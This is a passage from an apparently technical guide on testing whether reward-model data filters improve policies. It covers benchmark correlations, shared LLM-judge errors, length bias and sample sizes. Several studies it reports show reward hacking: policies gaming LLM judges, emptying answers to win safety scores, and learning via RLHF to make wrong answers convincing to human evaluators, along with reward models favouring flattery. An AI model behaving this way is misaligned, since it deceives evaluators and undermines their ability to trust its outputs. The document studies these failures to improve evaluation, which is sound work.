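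A benchmark that closely matches the subject of a task may still poorly predict how well reward models work for that task. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of answers of similar general quality, only one of which meets a particular user's needs. The researchers used six reward models for best-of-16 selection and for PPO training, and had a language model check the resulting answers against each user's requirements. The rank correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and the results of these checks was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For two earlier benchmarks of personal preferences, the correlation was at most 0.14.

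Ma and colleagues compare only six reward models, so their results don't show whether their benchmark is useless or, as they describe it, a faithful predictor. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach almost 0.9 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The narrow margins of error they report for each model's accuracy don't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the small number of models.

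### What a gain of one or two points is worth

Gains from filtering are often this small, as with the human review by Hu and colleagues and the repaired labels of Song and colleagues.

Malik and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much such a gain would improve answers. If comparisons are independent, raising pairwise accuracy from 80% to 82% adds about four points on a test with four answers. Among the nine well-matched reward models, four extra points on the benchmark go with about 0.8 extra points in best-of-16. Without the weakest of the nine, the increase is about 0.3. After PPO, the expected gain is roughly zero. The reward models differ in training data and settings, so these figures are only a rough guide to a filter's effect, but they suggest that a small gain in accuracy helps somewhat with selecting answers and very little with training the policy.

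A filter can also do more harm by changing the mix of prompts than good by cleaning the labels. With the same base model, a reward model trained only on Skywork data scored 67.1 on RewardBench 2, and the policy trained with it using PPO scored 57.0. A reward model trained on the Tulu data, which matched the policy's prompts, scored 55.5, but its policy scored 60.7. A filter that removes most of the advice requests from a mixed prompt set might raise the reward model's average accuracy but leave it poorly trained to score the advice requests used in policy training.

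A filter can be useful even if it leaves the reward model's accuracy unchanged, as experiments by Lin and colleagues showed. A filter that removed only the pairs in which annotators had rewarded length might likewise change few rankings on an ordinary test set, but still remove the cue that a policy would have learned to exploit.

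## How to test answer quality independently

A reward model's accuracy does not reliably predict small improvements in a policy, so a team that wants to know whether a filter helped has to compare the answers directly. The result can depend on who or what compares them.

### What makes an evaluator independent

An independent evaluator has had no part in choosing the training data, labelling it or rewarding the policy. This rules out circular tests, such as having GPT-4 grade a policy trained on labels that GPT-4 corrected. But an independent evaluator can still make the same mistakes as the one used in training. If both overrate confident answers, the policy learns to sound confident and the independent evaluator gives it a higher score for doing so.

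Judges from different companies share mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Frontier models from different providers shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did with each other. Frontier judges shared far fewer errors with small open-weight judges, but the small judges were right only about two thirds of the time.

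Adding more judges helps little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions that each had answers from 100 people. The nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. On one of the three datasets, their unanimous verdicts matched the human majority only 91% of the time. On all three datasets, the panel was at most 0.2 points more accurate than its best member.

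Mistakes shared by several judges can become more harmful when a policy is trained against one of those judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that policies trained against one LLM judge could also get high scores from other LLM judges without giving better answers.

### Verifiable answers

Checking a response against a known answer doesn't depend on taste, but it works for only some of the prompts in a mixed set, so a policy can improve at mathematics while its advice gets worse unnoticed. An automatic check can also miss the property that matters.

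*CogEvol* (2026) describes such a case in a model that writes interactive teaching pages. The reward came from models that scored screenshots, and by that measure game scores fell 9.7 points during training. When the team re-scored the games with a program that operated each page's controls, the drop was 36 points, because many games looked good but could not be played.

After the team added this check to the reward and retrained the model, the model's score on games rose from 18.8 to 57.6. That score is not an independent measure, because it comes from the same reward used in training. Human testers found 6 of 24 pages unusable before the change and 3 of 30 after it, but this is weak evidence of improvement, and the prompts differed somewhat. On an outside benchmark of interactive explanations, the two versions scored almost the same, with 58.0 before the change and 57.5 after it.

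Automatic checks can also reject good answers. An early version of the team's check for training data recognised only slider-like controls, and correcting it recovered 4,412 pages.

### A study in which the winner changed with the judge

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) compared two ways of choosing preference pairs for online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new answers and a judge labels pairs of them. One method chose pairs at random. The other, active selection, chose the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward. Both methods used the same number of labels.

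The judge that labelled the pairs also compared the trained policy's answers with the starting policy's. The win rates are averages over three runs on UltraFeedback prompts, with two reward models as judges, DeBERTa and the newer, stronger Skywork-Reward-V2.

| Policy | DeBERTa, random | DeBERTa, active | Skywork, random | Skywork, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | 45.9% | 53.4% |
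| Qwen3-1.7B | 74.3% | 63.1% | 42.6% | 61.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 77.3% | 62.1% | 53.0% | 56.0% |

Random selection did better than active selection for all three policies when DeBERTa was the judge, but worse for all three when Skywork was. A team that used only one of these judges could have reached either conclusion, depending on which it chose.

Some of this is noise, since several settings varied by more than 20 points between runs. The judge also supplied the training labels, so the table combines the effects of changing the evaluator and changing the training data. Scoring every policy with both judges would have separated the two. With three GPT-5 models as judges and a larger policy, random selection won each time, by 4 to 7 points.

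Win rates also rose when the policies became less capable. On harmlessness prompts with DeBERTa as the judge, random selection gave Qwen3-1.7B a win rate of 98%, while its accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by 5.3 points. In a run with Gemma 2B and a safety reward model, the average length of the sampled answers fell from 206 characters to zero, which anyone reading a few of them would have noticed. The win rate was still above 70%, perhaps because an empty answer can't be harmful.

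Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection has little advantage over random selection, especially since each round of it took 20 times as long. Their results support this for the one active selection method they tested and for policies of up to 7 billion parameters. Active selection avoided some severe capability losses on harmlessness prompts. But on UltraFeedback with Skywork as the judge, two of the three policies lost over 9 points of benchmark accuracy on average with either method.

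### Re-scoring with judges from other families

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) show a better approach in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, a study from the investment company Vanguard. They trained a small model to rewrite questions as search queries. One version of the reward measured only how well the search found passages containing the known answer. Another added a score from an LLM judge, which applied a rubric based on experts' comments on about 100 rewrites.

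Training on the rubric score would raise that score even if the search results got no better. The team therefore had a fixed language model answer each question from the retrieved passages. Two judge models from other model families, which had never seen the rubric, then scored these answers from 1 to 10.

Adding the rubric raised the average score from 7.43 to about 7.55 with three passages per question, and from 7.53 to between 7.59 and 7.62 with ten. Both judges scored every rubric-trained version higher than the version without the rubric. The share of questions with the answer among the first three passages, which doesn't depend on an LLM judge, also rose from 71.9% to about 74%.

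The gains are small, and the team gives no margins of error. The headline gain of 6 points in search results is relative to a policy trained with a right-or-wrong reward, which did worse than leaving the questions unchanged. The gain over the unchanged questions is about 2 points. The judges also saw the correct answer, which made their task closer to checking than to judging quality, and a team that tests advice or creative writing has no correct answer to show them.

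The paper presents consistent disagreement between the judges as evidence that they scored independently. Most of that disagreement comes from one judge giving higher scores throughout, with averages near 8.6 compared with the other's 6.4, so it is weak evidence about whether they make the same mistakes.

### Length and style in human comparisons

For open-ended requests, the usual alternative to an LLM judge is to ask people, but people also respond to features other than quality. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that longer, more confident or emoji-filled answers may win votes without being more informative. Some users may not read both answers carefully.

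A longer answer may contain more useful information, so a preference for longer answers isn't always a bias. Cases in which people see no difference between the answers are better evidence of bias. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, when people called a comparison a tie and the judges did not, the judges picked the longer answer 69% of the time. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o disagreed with people about 419 pairs of long answers, and in 248 of those pairs it chose the longer answer while people chose the shorter one.

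Human votes are least useful for detecting biases that people share with the reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favour agreeable answers about as much as people do, so if a policy learns to flatter, people may vote for it too.

### The dispute over misled evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each argument, with access to the story, and ten minutes to judge each program.

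Training raised the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 points but barely changed the share that were correct. The table shows how often people approved wrong answers:

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

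Some of the wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. People did worse than guessing on the story answers produced after training with the task-specific reward model, misjudging 58.5% of them.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious flaws in the story task. The reward model's input left out the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The policy's input included the story, but cut so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The policy ended up choosing the same option almost every time.

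They repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full story. They also used a newer policy and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it stayed near 50%. When they withheld the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing story therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, but not all of the original result.

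Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because people with little time can't check a long text either. Chandna and colleagues objected that the original paper doesn't mention this choice.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, since this policy could rarely have earned its reward by answering correctly. But the critique is less complete than its title suggests, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming policy. They did find that about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short.

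The flaws don't change the finding that evaluators approved many more wrong answers after training than before. A team that relies on human votes should therefore include some questions with known answers and measure how often people approve each policy's wrong answers. If people approve 40% of one policy's wrong answers and 55% of another's, the second policy can win more votes without being better.

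### A complete test of a filter

The following test would show whether a filter improves answers:

1. Before filtering, set aside a random sample of pairs for testing. Careful annotators relabel them without seeing the original labels or the filter's decisions, because wrong test labels hide real gains.
2. Train one reward model on all the remaining data, one on the filtered set, and one on a random subset with the same size and mix of domains as the filtered set. The last two get the same number of updates.
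3. Measure each reward model's pairwise accuracy on the same relabelled pairs, separately for each domain.
4. Use each reward model for best-of-N on the same sampled answers, and to train copies of one starting policy on the same prompts. Fix the rule for choosing the final checkpoint in advance.
5. Compare the answers on new prompts, without telling the evaluators which reward model was involved. Use verifiable correctness where possible, and people or independent judges elsewhere.

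Comparing the filtered set with the random subset shows whether the filter selects better data than chance, and comparing the filtered set with all the data shows whether filtering helps.

The evaluators should see half the pairs in one order and half in the other, and LLM judges should see every pair in both orders. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* favoured the answer shown first on every criterion, and they gave the same verdict on overall quality in both orders in only 70% of comparisons.

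Length needs a separate adjustment. One option is to fit a logistic regression that predicts the winner from the difference in length, then report the predicted win rate at equal length. Suppose the filtered policy wins 56% of comparisons and its answers are 20% longer. If length alone would raise a 50% win rate to about 53.6%, the adjusted win rate is about 52.4%.

Reporting scores both with and without a length correction is safer, because some of the extra length may be useful. Corrections can also penalize long answers too much. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models trained on data curated against long answers sometimes preferred short wrong answers to correct ones.

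### How many comparisons the test needs

To detect a win rate p that differs from 50%, with a two-sided significance level of 5% and a power of 80%, a team needs about

$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{0.25} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

independent comparisons. A power of 80% means that the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
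|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 53% | 2,200 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |

A test with 500 comparisons would thus usually miss a win rate of 52%.

These numbers apply when each prompt has one comparison. Several votes on the same prompt are not independent, so the team should average them first and calculate the uncertainty across prompts. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges voted on repeatedly drawn sets of 100 pairs. Counting every vote as independent gave a significant result in 79% of the sets, while counting each pair once did so in 52%.

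Best-of-N comparisons need fewer judgements because two reward models often select the same answer. If they do so on 60% of prompts, and those prompts count as ties, an overall win rate of 52% corresponds to 55% on the rest. The team then needs about 2,000 prompts but only about 780 judgements.

Policy training adds another source of chance, because two runs on the same data can produce different policies. Even in Oh and colleagues' more stable settings, where Skywork judged answers to harmlessness prompts, win rates had a standard deviation of about 1 to 3 points between runs. With a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two training sets takes about 16 runs on each. Comparing 4,900 answers from one run on each would show which policy is better, but not whether the filter caused the difference.

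A forecast can show whether such a test is worth running. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, estimate the gain from a small set of answers that several people have rated. For gentle optimisation, they approximate the gain in human-rated quality as

$$A\sqrt{d} + Bd,$$

where d measures how far optimisation moves the distribution of answers. A is √2 times the correlation between reward and quality, multiplied by the standard deviation of quality. B corrects for a gain that levels off or speeds up.

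Suppose a filter raises that correlation from 0.30 to 0.33. At d = 0.1, the largest value they checked, the first term grows by only 0.013 standard deviations. If quality is normally distributed and B is ignored, this corresponds to a win rate of about 50.4%, and detecting such a small difference would take over 100,000 comparisons. In their one experiment with actual DPO training, the gain was only about half of what this kind of idealised optimisation would give, and they measured it with a reward model rather than human judgements.

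At five minutes each, 4,900 human comparisons take about 400 hours, compared with 150 hours for the whole study by Wen and colleagues. A team might therefore use an LLM judge for most comparisons and have people judge a random sample.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) shows one way to validate a judge. Three people rated 150 answers for harm without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. The judge's rankings matched the raters' about as well as the raters' matched one another's, but the judge rated some kinds of answer as less harmful than the raters did. The paper therefore uses the judge's scores to measure changes in harm, not absolute levels.

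For a filter test, the human sample should include enough answers from each policy to show whether the judge's scores are biased toward one of them. Kohli cites a proof that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting its errors statistically can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed. A team that would have needed 4,900 human comparisons would still need at least 2,450.
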